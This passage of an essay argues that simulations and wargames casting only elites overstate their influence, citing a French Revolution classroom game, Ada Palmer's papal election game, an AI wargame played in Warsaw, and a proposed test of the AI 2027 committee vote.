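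Historians face the same difficulty when they study only the few men in each capital who chose war in 1914. Those men's letters and diaries will contain reasons for fighting, and a historian who reads little else will probably explain the war by those reasons.

Giving ordinary people a role in a simulation can change how it ends. At Notre Dame, students of the historian Katie Jarvis act out the French Revolution, and Notre Dame Magazine's *Cool Classes* says the simulation ends differently every year. One year the crowd, whose members have no vote in the National Assembly, won by seizing the Assembly and introducing direct democracy. In another year the king conspired with foreign troops, lured the Assembly into an ambush and restored absolute monarchy. The crowd could not have won if Jarvis had cast only deputies and the king.

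Palmer also has some students play humbler roles, as clerks who count votes. Getting Smart's *Ada Palmer on Learning From the Past and the Future* explains that information a clerk passes to a cardinal can affect both the election and the war that follows. Such a clerk is eventful in Hook's sense, but still works at the centre of power, whereas a Roman baker has no comparable way to affect the election.

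Ordinary people can still lose in a game that gives them a role. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played a game about advanced AI in Warsaw. *AGI Animals Wargame* reports that moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overwhelmed their campaigns. Mass protest struggled against political crackdowns, partly because the risk of war made governments more worried about unrest. This supports the view that a few governments would dominate an AI crisis. But the organisers had to decide how well a crackdown works, much as Palmer had to decide how rich each cardinal was.

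Organisers could test the assumption instead of building it in. They could run the committee's vote from *AI 2027* twenty times with only officials and executives playing, then twenty times with added players as engineers, investors and foreign rivals who could disobey or move first. They would need to record what happened six months after each vote. If the committee chose to slow down equally often in both versions but the slowdown usually collapsed in the second, the leaders-only game would have exaggerated how much their decision mattered.
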